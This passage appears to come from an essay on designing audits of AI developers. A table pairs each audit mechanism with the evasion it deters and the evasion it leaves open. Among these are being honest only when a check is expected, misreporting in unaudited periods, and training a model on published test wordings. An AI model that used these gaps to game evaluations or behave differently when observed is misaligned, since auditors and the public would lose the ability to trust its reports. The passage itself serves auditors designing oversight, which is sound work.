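| Announced shortlist | Good knowledge of the developer's costs | Neglect on the listed dimensions | Everything off the list |
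| Minimum sample | More test cases per report | Falsehoods that hide behind thin evidence | Smaller falsehoods and unaudited periods |
| Escalation | Many extra checks, but only after suspicion | Repeated misreporting | A developer that is honest whenever it expects a check |
| Worst-in-class scoring | Several versions of each case, with checked labels | Choosing or training for favourable versions | Versions that nobody has listed |
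| Security-game allocation | Estimates of gains and harms | Misreporting where it pays most | Errors in those estimates |
| Weighting of test items | Estimates of value, cost and noise | Neglect of valuable work that is already tested | Misreporting, and anything untested |
| Register and run logs | Little money, but complete records | Selective reporting | Tests that the developer never plans |

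A secret random draw is probably the best first step for an auditor with little money, because it spreads the checks she already makes over every dimension. She can follow up the risks described in a system card and still reserve a share of her checks for the draw. But random selection can't make a weak check stronger, so some of the budget may be better spent on larger samples or more skilled testers.

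Several of the remedies work better together. If the audit schedule is private, a company can't save its lies for unaudited reports. A minimum sample prevents it from hiding them behind thin evidence, and escalation makes repeated lying risky. But secrecy can conflict with worst-in-class scoring, because Burnat and Davidson's guarantee relies on classes that the auditor publishes in advance, and a developer could train its model on every published wording. An auditor of AI models could instead publish the rule for which wordings count as the same request and keep the wordings themselves secret until the test is over.
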